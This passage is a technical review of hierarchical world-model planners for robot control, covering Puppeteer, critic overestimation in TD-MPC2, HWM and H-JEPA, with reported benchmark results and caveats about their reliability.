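*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) describes Puppeteer, which uses TD-MPC2 at two levels to control a humanoid with 56 joints. Each level has its own world model, critics and policy prior.

The lower level, or tracking agent, receives the state of the robot's body and a command specifying where the head, hands and feet should go. It then plans the joint movements to get them there. It learned to do this from 836 clips of human motion, using a mixture of recorded imitation attempts and its own practice.

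The upper level, or puppeteering agent, also receives a camera image. It earns the reward for the actual task, such as running along a corridor or jumping over gaps, and searches over commands of 15 numbers, three coordinates for each of the five body parts. Its world model predicts what will happen if the tracking agent receives a given command, so the puppeteering agent doesn't need to work out how to move each joint. The tracking agent stays fixed during this stage, and designers can reuse it for every task.

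Puppeteer's upper level handles vision and chooses where to go, while its lower level handles the mechanics of moving the body. Both levels act at every time step and look three steps ahead, so the upper level's commands are not macro-actions, and it doesn't plan further into the future than the lower one.

#### Comparison with single-level control

The Puppeteer paper compares its method with a single TD-MPC2 agent that controlled all 56 joints directly. Over eight tasks, with three training runs each, the two earned similar rewards except on the stairs, where TD-MPC2 earned more. They differed mainly in how they moved. On the stairs, where the reward depended on forward speed, TD-MPC2 learned to roll up the steps while Puppeteer walked.

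In a user study, 46 students each compared ten pairs of clips. They judged Puppeteer more natural in 449 of 460 comparisons, TD-MPC2 more natural in 2 and the two equally natural in 9. On the hurdles task, Puppeteer also stayed up longer during training, averaging 101 steps per episode compared with 71 for TD-MPC2.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having two levels, because only Puppeteer learned from human motion. A single-level agent with the same data might also have moved more naturally. The result still shows that a planner can satisfy its reward in a way its designers didn't want. Puppeteer avoided rolling although its reward had no term for natural movement, probably because its lower level had learned from clips of people.

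#### The price of a fall

An episode ends if any part of the humanoid other than its feet touches the floor. Both levels learn to predict this event, and the planner gives less weight to all rewards after a likely fall. For example, a plan might be expected to earn 3 during the rollout and 97 afterwards. If the model predicts a 50 per cent chance of a fall at the end of the rollout, the plan's score drops from 100 to 51.5.

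Falling thus works like a penalty whose size depends on how much future reward the robot would lose. If that loss were small, the robot would have little incentive to stay upright.

### What planning adds to the same agent's policy

A planner can improve an agent in three ways. It can find a better action when the agent acts. During training, it can lead the agent into situations that give the networks better data, and it can produce better targets for those networks to learn from. An experiment that removes the planner entirely measures the combined effect of all three.

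In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested the purposes of search in MuZero separately. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board and three simulated bodies. They trained each variant ten times per task and scaled scores so that an untrained agent got 0 and full MuZero got 100. The simplest variant looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and chose actions directly from its policy. The other variants added full search for one or more purposes.

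| Variant | Search for training targets | Search to act in training | Search to act in testing | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | no | no | no | 46.7 |
| Learn | yes | no | no | 68.5 |
| Data | no | yes | no | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | yes | yes | no | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100 |

Full search raised the score by 53.3 points. Of these, 43.6 were present when the trained agent acted from its policy alone, and search at the time of acting added the other 9.7. In a further test that excluded Go, Hamrick and colleagues ran the same trained agents with and without search and found a difference of 7.4 points. Most tasks gained little from search at the time of acting. The clear exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum.

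More search didn't help much either. Raising the number of simulations to 625 left the median score 4.7 points below that of the normal agent, which used 50 or fewer on these tasks. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. These results suggest that, for a familiar task, designers can often train an agent with a planner and then run it without one. They are weaker evidence about new tasks. Agents trained on a few mazes gained slightly from search in unfamiliar mazes, but did much worse than agents trained on those mazes directly.

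#### The evidence from TD-MPC2 and Puppeteer

Planning appears to matter more for complex robot bodies. Chang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with a version that acted from its policy prior, and found that the planner substantially improved performance on nearly all of the simulated control tasks they tested. The Puppeteer paper replaced the planner with the policy prior at each level in turn and concluded that planning at both levels was critical. It suggests this is because the robot has so many joints to coordinate. Neither comparison shows whether planning helped by choosing better actions or by producing better training data.

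*Dream-MPC* (2026) provides some evidence of how the planner affects the training data. It tested how TD-MPC2's critics valued a stronger agent's actions on a task in which a simulated dog runs. Critics from an agent trained without the planner gave every episode nearly the same value, far below the true values. Critics from an agent trained with the planner also underestimated the actions, but by much less. The planner had evidently led the agent to better situations than its policy would have found. It can't have improved the critics' targets directly, because TD-MPC2 computes those with the policy prior.

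*Second Thoughts* (2026) reports a related result for a different agent on three precise manipulation tasks. The planner normally chose 97 per cent of the actions, and the agent's mean score was 0.53. When the planner chose only 47 per cent, the score fell to 0.16.

### How a planner exploits its critic

Search favours plans that the critic overrates, which is the problem Byrnes raised about LeCun's design. The critic is most likely to overrate unusual actions, which are rare in its training data and which search is good at finding.

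Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents the true simulator and a breadth-first search, which tries every action at each level before going deeper, and performance collapsed. Sokoban has five possible actions, so a search with five simulations tries each one and takes the action with the best estimated outcome. This did substantially worse than following the policy without search. Since the simulator made no mistakes, the fault had to lie with the critic, which was unreliable for actions the policy seldom took. MuZero's usual search avoids most of these actions because the policy guides it.

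TD-MPC2's critics can greatly overestimate reward. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared their estimates with the reward the policy prior earned. The estimates were too high by 15 per cent for a simple hopping robot and 231 per cent for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, they were too high by 746 per cent on a sliding task and 2,159 per cent on a running task.

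An agent that plans may never try the actions its critic overrates, so it may never correct such errors. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example. An agent can start on the left or the right of a small network of states with two end points, and its critic overrates the worse one. From the left, looking one step ahead is enough to find the better end point, so the agent never visits the worse one and never corrects the error. When it later starts on the right, the same error leads it to the worse one. An agent without a planner would have followed the critic's mistake straight away and learned from the result.

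The same thing can happen on a larger scale in TD-MPC2. The critics' targets depend on actions the policy would take, but the training data contain actions the planner took. If the critics overrate one of the policy's actions and the planner never executes it, no real reward corrects the estimate. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to other states, and the policy learns to prefer the overrated action. *Dream-MPC* found that the value estimates of TD-MPC2's critics were too low, but it tested them on the actions of a much better agent. A critic can underestimate good actions that are missing from its training data and still overestimate the actions its own policy prefers.

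TD-MPC2 can still perform well because looking ahead limits the damage. Let $\xi$ be the critic's largest error. According to bounds that Lin and colleagues use, an agent that looks one step ahead can lose up to $2\gamma\xi/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best possible behaviour. A planner with horizon $H$, a perfect model and a perfect search can lose up to

$$\frac{2\gamma^H \xi}{1-\gamma^H}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is $198\xi$ for one step and about $65\xi$ for three, so planning three steps ahead cuts the worst case by two-thirds. This reduction assumes the critic's error stays the same, but the mismatch between planner and policy can increase that error.

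Search can even make an agent worse. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, which has a similar network and learns a world model but normally acts from its policy. MR.Q's performance fell consistently, although its predictions were about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. They attribute the decline to overestimation, which arose when the planner collected the data but the policy chose the actions for the critics' targets.

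### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Bringing the policy closer to the planner

Lin and colleagues changed how TD-MPC2 trains its policy. Their version, TD-M(PC)², still rewards the policy for choosing actions that the critics rate highly, but it also rewards staying close to the planner's recorded actions. The critics' targets then mostly involve actions for which the agent has real data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. It greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks where they had measured it, and more than doubled the average reward on HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks. The gain was small on bodies that are easier to control.

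They also tried a policy trained only to copy the planner, without the critics, and it did nearly as well. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) builds an agent, BMPC, on this idea. Its policy imitates the planner, and its critic learns from predictions in which the policy chooses the actions, so the critic learns from the same behaviour it evaluates. LeCun also proposed training a policy to imitate a planner in a similar way, but to let his agent act quickly without planning.

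#### Making the planner more cautious

A planner can also treat disagreement among the critics as a warning. Suppose three critics value the end of plan A at 39, 40 and 41, and the end of plan B at 30, 35 and 60. Plan B has the higher average, 41.7 against 40, but only because one critic valued it at 60. A planner that used the lowest value for each plan would choose A, by 39 to 30, and so would one that subtracted the standard deviation from the average.

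TD-MPC2 takes the lower of two estimates when it trains its critics, but its planner uses the average of two. Chang and colleagues used a more cautious estimate in the search, the minimum over a group of critics. Planning helped the resulting agent, MRS.Q, although it had hurt MR.Q. MRS.Q also improved on leading methods, both with and without search, across more than 50 tasks.

Hansen and colleagues tested a penalty for disagreement in 2023, on an agent trained on a fixed dataset covering 80 tasks. A moderate penalty raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0 without further training. A penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 44.1, probably because the planner avoided too many good but unfamiliar actions.

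#### Combining the two

In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) make three further changes to TD-M(PC)² and call the resulting system PL-MPC. The critics' targets include several rewards before the bootstrapped estimate, which makes the targets less dependent on earlier estimates. The planner subtracts a penalty when the critics disagree, and policy training gives more weight to copying the planner's actions from successful episodes. The table gives average rewards for PL-MPC and its predecessors on some of the 13 HumanoidBench tasks, with the spread across training runs. The last row averages the results for all 13 tasks.

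| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC | Benchmark target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 196 ± 122 | 358 ± 152 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 | 700 |
| Slide | 210 ± 39 | 498 ± 18 | 902 ± 24 | 910 ± 7 | 700 |
| Sit (hard) | 744 ± 165 | 576 ± 44 | 821 ± 64 | 635 ± 233 | 750 |
| Hurdle | 86 ± 26 | 165 ± 64 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 | 700 |
| Balance (hard) | 102 ± 17 | 104 ± 23 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 | 800 |
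| All 13 tasks | 362 | 527 | 674 | 702 | – |

Most of PL-MPC's improvement over TD-MPC2 comes from keeping the policy close to the planner, which raises the average by 86 per cent. PL-MPC's additional changes raise it by another 4 per cent, and this gain comes entirely from the hurdle and hard balancing tasks. On the other 11 tasks, its average is slightly lower than TD-M(PC)²'s. Its results also vary widely between training runs, so the size of the gains on those two tasks is uncertain.

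*Second Thoughts* tests another safeguard, a gate that decides whether to accept the planner's action. Without the gate, the mean score on the three manipulation tasks fell from 0.53 to 0.32, even though the planner chose the same share of actions. The gate helped a great deal on two tasks and made little difference on the third.

Penalties for disagreement can also miss errors, because critics that learned from the same data may make the same mistake and therefore agree. Boyalakuntla and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as a rough sign of uncertainty, not a measurement of the critics' error. Cost critics like those in SafeDreamer and SPOWL would have the same weakness, though for them the dangerous error is underestimating the cost.

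## HWM: two-level planning on a robot arm

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, which LeCun co-wrote, introduced HWM in April 2026 and tested it on a real robot arm and in simulation. HWM's upper level predicts further ahead than its lower level and passes down a nearby subgoal, which the lower level searches for actions to reach. Puppeteer's two levels both predict three steps ahead and rely on a critic for everything later, whereas HWM has no critic. On the arm, HWM adds a second level to a planner called V-JEPA 2-AC, so comparing the two shows what the second level contributes.

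### V-JEPA 2-AC, the single-level planner

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained the planner's world model at Meta in two stages. In the first, they hid parts of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network to predict the latent states of the hidden parts from the visible ones. This produced an encoder with about a billion parameters that had learned from a very wide range of scenes.

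Internet video contains no record of robot commands, so this network could not predict the effect of an action. In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a smaller network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset of people operating a Franka robot arm. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The smaller network takes the current latent state, the state of the hand and an action, and predicts the latent state a quarter of a second later. The training used no rewards or task labels and included both failed and successful attempts.

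A user sets the task with an image of the desired result. Like other goal-image planners without a critic, V-JEPA 2-AC scores a plan by its final distance from the goal's latent state, $z_g$:

$$J(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \lVert z_H - z_g \rVert_1$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The planner minimises it with CEM, executes the first action and plans again. In Assran and colleagues' tests, the planner looked only one action ahead and took 16 seconds to compute each action. A planner using Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples.

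Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in the Droid dataset. Given a single goal image, the arm reached the right position in every trial, grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and grasped a box in 25 per cent. They had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the model must infer the directions of the arm's movements from the image.

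The arm could also pick up an object and place it elsewhere, succeeding 80 per cent of the time with the cup and 65 per cent with the box. For this task, however, the planner was given two extra images, one of the hand grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. It planned towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4, so people had done the higher-level planning.

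### Tasks that require moving away from the goal

Pick-and-place is hard when the planner has only the final image, because the arm must first move away from the goal. Suppose a cup stands on the left of a table, the hand is in the middle, and the goal image shows both on the right. The distance to the goal image might start at 10. Moving the empty hand to the right could reduce it to 7, since the hand would then be in the correct place. Moving to the cup could raise it to 12, and only carrying the cup across would bring it near 0. A planner that cannot plan as far ahead as the last step compares 7 with 12 and moves the hand to the right without the cup. Replanning from there doesn't help, because any move back towards the cup increases the distance.

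A longer horizon helps only if the search finds the whole sequence of approaching, grasping, lifting and carrying. CEM is unlikely to find it by chance, and its early rounds favour sequences that take the shortcut. In the HWM pick-and-place trials, V-JEPA 2-AC planned six actions ahead and still failed every time.

The world model was good enough. When V-JEPA 2-AC was given one hand-made image of the grasp for each task, its success rate rose from 0 to 80 per cent with both objects. A critic might also have solved the problem by giving a high value to states in which the hand holds the cup, but the recordings contained no rewards to train it on. HWM generates its own intermediate targets.

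### How HWM learns macro-actions

HWM uses two world models. The lower one has the same design as V-JEPA 2-AC and predicts the effect of one primitive action at a time. The upper one predicts the effect of a macro-action. For the robot arm, both models learned from about 130 hours of recordings from the Droid and RoboSet datasets. The single-level planner in the comparison used the same data.

To train the upper model, the researchers took recorded segments of up to four seconds and chose three moments from each as waypoints: the start, the end and a random point between them. A network called the action encoder, $A$, compresses all the actions between one waypoint and the next into a macro-action, $l_k$. The upper model, $F^{(2)}$, then predicts the latent state at the next waypoint:

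$$l_k = A(a_{t_k}, \dots, a_{t_{k+1}-1}), \qquad \hat z_{t_{k+1}} = F^{(2)}(z_{t_k}, l_k)$$

Here $t_k$ is the time of waypoint $k$. The model can also use earlier waypoints, which the formula omits. Training adjusts the action encoder and the upper model together to reduce the difference between the predicted state and the encoding of the real image. As a result, the macro-action holds information that helps predict the next waypoint. The encoder reduces ten arm actions from 70 numbers to 4.

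The researchers chose four numbers after trying other sizes. The upper level could not form valid plans with fewer, and with more it tended to propose subgoals that the lower level could not reach, because reaching them itself required a detour.

### One cycle of two-level planning

HWM plans in five steps.

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latent states $z_0$ and $z_g$.
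2. The upper level uses CEM to find the sequence of macro-actions whose last predicted state is closest to $z_g$.
3. The planner takes the predicted state after the first macro-action, $\tilde z_1$, as the subgoal.
4. The lower level uses CEM to find primitive actions whose last predicted state is closest to $\tilde z_1$.
5. The robot executes the first action and takes a new image, and both levels plan again.

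On the arm, each level plans two of its own steps. In the cup example, the first macro-action could take the hand to the cup and the second could carry the cup across. The upper level scores only the state after both, so the first can move the hand away from the goal without penalty. The lower level then has a target it can approach directly.

The lower level can use the upper level's prediction as its goal because both models share the same latent space. Zhang and colleagues point out that H-JEPA instead gives each level its own latent space.

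The upper search needs limits because macro-actions have no physical scale and many combinations of their four numbers correspond to nothing in the recordings. HWM stores the last 4,096 macro-actions from training and starts the search from their mean and spread. It also keeps each number between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its stored values.

### Results on the robot arm

The pick-and-place tests used 10 pairs of start and goal positions, with a cup and then with a box. Another seven tasks involved opening or closing a drawer. Each planner ran five times on every configuration, always with a single goal image. The table gives success rates with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

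| Task | Trials per planner | V-JEPA 2-AC | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a cup | 50 | 0% (0–7) | 70% (55–82) |
| Pick and place a box | 50 | 0% (0–7) | 60% (45–74) |
| Open or close a drawer | 35 | 30% (15–46) | 70% (54–85) |

HWM achieved this with a smaller search. Based on the published settings, it made about 98,000 predictions per plan across both levels, compared with 216,000 for the single-level planner.

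The intervals are too narrow, however, because they treat all the trials as independent. Repeating a configuration added little information, since V-JEPA 2-AC had the same result in all five trials of every configuration, and so did HWM in 21 of its 27. If each start-goal pair counts once, HWM succeeded with the cup on 7 of 10 pairs, for an interval of roughly 35 to 93 per cent. The gain on pick-and-place is still convincing, since the single-level planner never succeeded. The evidence from the drawers is weaker. Both planners solved two tasks that needed only a straight push or pull, HWM solved three more, and both failed the remaining two.

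HWM's failures came mainly from misjudged depth and from near misses. The researchers suggest that its coarse subgoals can lose details that the lower level needs for precise movements. The test with hand-made images supports this, because HWM then succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with each object. Relying on its own subgoals therefore lowered its success rate by 10 percentage points on the cup and 20 on the box.

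### Push-T and unfamiliar mazes

The researchers also added an upper level to two other world models. For Push-T they used DINO-WM, whose encoder was pretrained on images, and took each goal from 25, 50 or 75 steps later in a recorded run. For the mazes, where the task is to steer a ball using a view from above, they used PLDM, a much smaller model trained from scratch. PLDM was trained on 25 mazes and tested on 20 new ones. The table also includes HIQL, the most successful of the three reactive policies compared.

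| Task and distance to the goal | Single-level planner | HWM | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, 25 steps | 84% | 89% | 55% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 55% | 78% | 30% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 17% | 61% | 20% |
| Mazes, 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Mazes, 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% | 73% |
| Mazes, 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% | 48% |

The second level helps more as the goal gets further away, although HWM's success rate also falls. The gain on the longest maze routes is uncertain, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives 63 per cent rather than 44 per cent for what appears to be the same single-level model. Using the higher figure would reduce the gain from 39 points to 20.

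Further tests suggest that the hierarchy itself produces the improvement. HWM has more parameters than the single-level planner, but enlarging the single-level model to about the same size on Push-T lowered its success rate at 50 steps from 55 to 35 per cent. Compressing the actions also helped. In the mazes, success fell from 95 to 52 per cent on medium routes and from 83 to 37 per cent on long ones when the upper level searched over uncompressed action sequences.

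When the researchers replaced each macro-action with the hand's overall displacement, the resulting plans matched an expert's movements less well. Their similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.88 for learned macro-actions, where 1 means the same direction. Displacement does not include the path the hand took, so it cannot distinguish a detour from a straight movement.

The number of steps between waypoints has less effect on success once it is large enough. On the longest maze routes, HWM succeeded in 75 to 78 per cent of trials with gaps of 10 to 14 steps, but in 50 per cent with gaps of 6. At medium distances, it matched or exceeded the single-level planner's success rate with a quarter to a third of the computation.

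#### A test on a smaller world model

The improvement does not always carry over to other models. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a similar upper level to LeWorldModel, a compact world model, and left its lower level unchanged. On Push-T, the two-level planner did worse at every distance. The success rate fell from 94.0 to 89.3 per cent at 25 steps, from 52.7 to 38.7 at 50, and from 18.0 to 15.3 at 75.

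The subgoals were the main problem. When Caselli and colleagues replaced them with real later states from the recordings, the lower level succeeded in 73.3 per cent of trials at 50 steps. They then measured the upper model's mean squared prediction error over two macro-actions. With macro-actions from recorded runs, the error was 0.081 after the first and 0.216 after the second. With macro-actions that CEM had chosen, it was 0.347 and then 0.011. CEM had found plans that appeared to finish almost perfectly but passed through a poor first subgoal, which is the only part of the plan that the lower level receives.

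Caselli and colleagues reduced the problem by searching only near macro-actions from the training data. This raised success to 48.7 per cent at 50 steps and 32.7 per cent at 75. Planning all the subgoals once and then following them in order raised success at 50 steps to 64.0 per cent but lowered it at 75 steps to 22.0 per cent, probably because the planner could not correct a bad early plan.

HWM's limits on macro-actions serve the same purpose, and its Push-T model has about three times as many parameters. Either difference might explain why HWM did better. Caselli and colleagues do not take their results as evidence against hierarchy in general. On a second task, moving a cube, their unrestricted two-level planner raised success at 75 steps from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent.

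### Planning compared with reactive policies

The gains over V-JEPA 2-AC show that two levels of planning can be better than one, but not that planning is better than acting directly from a learned policy. Nobody has tested HWM's networks with the search removed, and the available comparisons use policies with different designs and often different data.

#### Vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action model is a reactive policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. One of the best known, π0.5, succeeded in 68 per cent of 100 cup trials and 36 per cent of 100 box trials. An earlier model, π0-FAST, achieved 52 and 18 per cent. HWM's 70 per cent on the cup is no real improvement on π0.5, but its 60 per cent on the box is substantially better, though the small number of configurations makes this comparison less certain.

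The two policies, π0.5 and π0-FAST, had about 77 times as much training data as HWM, though that figure evidently leaves out the internet video used to train HWM's encoder. They also had a second camera on the robot's wrist. But they had to take their goal in words, and they misinterpreted some, such as "platform" and "shelf". The researchers tried seven instructions, and the one that worked was to put the cup on the plate, so the researchers marked the target position with a plate. Given these differences, the results can't establish whether search or something else gave HWM its lead on the box.

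Octo, another reactive policy, received the same goal images as HWM. With these alone it never succeeded at pick-and-place, and the hand-made grasp images raised its success rate to only 20 per cent with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. It succeeded in 43 per cent of the drawer trials, compared with 30 per cent for V-JEPA 2-AC and 70 per cent for HWM.

#### Goal-conditioned policies

In HIQL, one policy proposes a subgoal and another acts to reach it, so it has a hierarchy but doesn't search. HWM did better than HIQL at every distance, by 34 to 48 percentage points on Push-T and by 12 to 35 in the mazes. The other two methods, GCIQL and HILP, did worse than HIQL throughout. The researchers tuned HIQL, GCIQL and HILP separately for each distance.

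Single-level planning easily beat HIQL at short distances, but HIQL was slightly ahead at the longest distance in each task, by 20 per cent to 17 on Push-T and 48 to 44 in the mazes. If the higher figure of 63 per cent for the single-level maze planner is used, the planner would be ahead in the mazes instead. On these tasks, planning clearly beat a reactive policy at long distances only when it was hierarchical.

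#### The Tower of Hanoi

A test from October 2026 separates skill at individual movements from the ability to combine them. In *Vector-Quantized World Model*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, the shortest solution takes 15 moves. The researchers ran six test cases three times each and measured how much of the task the robot completed.

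After training on complete solutions, π0.5 completed 100 per cent of a single-move task but only 23 per cent of the 15-move puzzle. When trained only on sequences of at most five moves, it completed 3 per cent of the full puzzle. V-JEPA 2-AC made no progress even on the single-move task, but completed 94 per cent of it when given six hand-picked subgoal images per move. It had similarly succeeded at pick-and-place once given a grasp image.

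Xu and colleagues' own planner completed 100 per cent of the full puzzle after training on short sequences. It groups latent states into a limited set of targets, based on how quickly a learned controller can reach them, and searches for the shortest route through the set. It plans once, and then the controller, a reactive policy, follows the route. The result suggests that planning is most useful when a task combines familiar movements into a sequence that was not in the training data. Xu and colleagues did not test HWM, so it is unknown whether HWM's shorter plans would be enough for such a puzzle.

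### Safety and the two scores

Both of HWM's scores measure only the distance in latent space between the last state of a rollout and a target. Neither score includes a learned critic or a safety term, and HWM has no safety filter or hard constraint against unsafe states. If the hand hits something on the way and leaves no visible trace in the last state, the plan's score doesn't change.

The planners limit their actions to keep the predictions accurate. Assran and colleagues restricted each movement of the hand to about 13 centimetres because their model's training data contained few larger ones. HWM restricts its macro-actions for the same reason. These limits may also prevent some violent movements, but they are the same whether or not a person is in front of the hand.

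The robot broke the drawer during Octo's drawer trials, which is why there are no drawer results for π0.5 or π0-FAST. Octo is a reactive policy, so planning did not cause the damage, but HWM's scores would have penalised the same damage only if it showed in the predicted final image.

A collision penalty would be as hard to place in HWM as in LeCun's driving example, because on the arm the lower level looks only two actions ahead. The upper level predicts only the states at waypoints, which can be seconds apart. If the hand would hit an obstacle between two waypoints, the predicted states at both could still be free of collision. The upper level would need a separate estimate of what happens during each macro-action, which HWM does not learn.

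## H-JEPA: planning at several levels of abstraction

HWM's two levels predict over different lengths of time, but they use the same latent state. H-JEPA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, gives each level its own latent space. A walking robot has to predict its legs in detail for the next step or two, but to plan a whole route it mainly needs its position. If one latent state holds both, the distance to a goal image depends partly on whether the legs match the pose in the image, which is a poor indicator of how much of the route remains. The design follows a 2022 sketch by LeCun, who is a co-author. H-JEPA has no reward, critic or safety rule.

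### The one-level starting point

The bottom level of H-JEPA is LeWorldModel, a JEPA with 15 million parameters that a single graphics processor can train in a few hours. Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, which has a frozen encoder, LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together on recorded images and actions. This risks collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same latent state, making every prediction correct but useless.

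A second term in the training loss, called SIGReg, prevents this. It projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a standard bell curve. If the states were identical, they would all have the same value along any given direction, so the penalty would be large.

Like V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel scores a plan only by how far from the goal it ends. Its designers searched for plans with CEM, but Zhang and colleagues used gradient descent, both at every level of H-JEPA and for the one-level baseline.

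### Adding levels

The level-2 encoder takes every second latent state from level 1 and encodes it as a new latent state. As in HWM, an action encoder compresses the level-1 actions between consecutive level-2 states, here two, into a macro-action of four numbers, and a level-2 predictor learns to predict the next level-2 state. Levels 3 and 4 repeat the pattern. In the simulated tests, one prediction covers 5 simulator steps at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4.

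Each level $\ell$ has the same two-part loss. Leaving out the earlier states that the predictor can also use, it is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} = \lVert F^{(\ell)}(z_t^{(\ell)}, a_t^{(\ell)}) - z_{t+1}^{(\ell)} \rVert^2 + \lambda_\ell \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z^{(\ell)})$$

where $F^{(\ell)}$ is the predictor and $Z^{(\ell)}$ is a batch of latent states. All the levels train at once, and errors at the upper levels also adjust the encoders below.

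The prediction term encourages abstraction because an encoder can reduce the error by leaving out whatever is hard to predict. In the time one level-3 prediction covers, a robot's legs may swing through a whole stride while its body moves only a little, so the robot's position is easier to predict than its pose. SIGReg stops the encoder from reducing the error by leaving out everything.

### Planning from the top down

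Visual AntMaze is a simulated maze in which a four-legged robot, the ant, has to reach the place shown in a goal image. One planning cycle with three levels runs as follows.

1. The encoders compute the current state and the goal state at all three levels.
2. Level 3 searches for macro-actions whose last predicted state is closest to the level-3 goal.
3. The first state that this plan predicts becomes the subgoal for level 2.
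4. Level 2 searches over two of its own steps for a way to reach the subgoal. Its predictions are level-2 states, so the planner passes the last one through the level-3 encoder before measuring the distance.
5. Level 1 searches in the same way for real actions that lead to the first state in level 2's plan.
6. The ant acts for 10 simulator steps, and the cycle starts again.

Passing a prediction through the encoder above is called lifting. Level 1 minimises

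$$J = \lVert E^{(2)}(\hat z_2^{(1)}) - \hat z_1^{(2)} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat z_2^{(1)}$ is its own prediction after two steps, $E^{(2)}$ is the level-2 encoder and $\hat z_1^{(2)}$ is the subgoal. HWM doesn't need this step.

Lifting gives the lower level some freedom. Suppose the level-2 state held only the ant's position, and the subgoal was the point (4, 7). Two plans that brought the ant there, one with its left legs forward and the other with its right legs forward, would score the same, so level 1 could use whichever was easier.

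### What the upper levels discard

Zhang and colleagues tested what each level retains by freezing the trained models and fitting small networks, called probes, to recover physical quantities from the latent states. They scaled the errors so that 0 means accurate recovery and 1 means no better than always guessing the average.

In Visual AntMaze, the probes recovered the ant's position accurately at all four levels, but their errors on its body state, such as joint angles and speeds, grew with each level. FourRoom, a simple navigation task, gave a similar result. Its agent is a dot that moves between four rooms, while a second dot, the distractor, moves independently and jumps to a random place every 35 steps on average. The upper levels kept the agent's position and gradually lost the distractor's.

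But in Push-T and in Cube, where a simulated arm picks up and places a cube, the probes recovered every quantity about as well at level 2 as at level 1. Zhang and colleagues relate this difference between environments to how quickly parts of the scene change. In a typical AntMaze recording, the ant's position varied over about 35 level-1 steps and its body state over about 4. Across the three environments where level 2 lost detail, the fastest-changing part of the scene varied 3 to 13 times as quickly as the slowest. In Push-T, Cube and a set of real robot recordings, the ratio was below 2.

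Speed is a rough proxy for unpredictability, because a fast but regular motion can be easy to predict. The pattern is also only suggestive, since it comes from six environments, but it fits the training loss, which rewards dropping a detail only if it is hard to predict.

### Results by depth

Zhang and colleagues used one set of tasks to choose the number of candidate plans for each model, within a fixed compute limit, then tested the models on 50 new tasks per environment. They trained every model three times. The table gives mean success rates in per cent, with standard errors.

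| Environment | 1 level (LeWorldModel) | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18.0 ± 3.5 | 39.3 ± 3.7 | 73.3 ± 3.5 | 63.3 ± 7.7 |
| FourRoom | 40.7 ± 6.8 | 81.3 ± 6.7 | 96.0 ± 1.1 | 80.0 ± 4.0 |
| Cube | 32.0 ± 6.1 | 47.3 ± 2.7 | 60.0 ± 5.0 | 55.3 ± 4.4 |
| Push-T | 40.0 ± 2.3 | 45.3 ± 1.3 | 17.3 ± 3.5 | 0.7 ± 0.7 |

The gain on AntMaze is large, but the exact figures are less certain than the standard errors suggest. In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained H-JEPA with the official settings and the same planner, and got success rates on AntMaze of 45, 59 and 62 per cent with two, three and four levels. Their three-level rate was much lower than in the original results, and adding a fourth level did not reduce it. The drop from three levels to four in the original results may therefore be due to chance.

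Another reason to be careful with the Cube results is that the task is so short that the three- and four-level planners skip everything above level 2. Planning at more levels therefore can't explain why the three-level model beat the two-level one. Training with an extra level may have changed the lower levels, or the difference may be noise.

#### Why Push-T fails with three levels

Zhang and colleagues think the three-level model had too little data on Push-T. A training clip has to fit inside one recording, and models with more levels need longer clips, at least 61 simulator steps for three levels and 121 for four. Push-T recordings last 125 steps on average, so the three-level model was trained on 58 per cent as many clips per pass through the data as LeWorldModel, and the four-level model on 14 per cent. In the other environments, the three-level models were trained on at least 75 per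 cent as many clips as LeWorldModel.

Nobody has tested this by recording longer episodes. Li and colleagues' results make a search failure less likely, since replacing the planner on their three-level Push-T models raised success from 15 per cent to at most 18 per cent. They blame the poor four-level results on the top level's steps, which each cover half of an 80-step episode and so are too coarse for a task that depends on when and where the pusher touches the block. Both explanations could be true.

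#### One latent space or several

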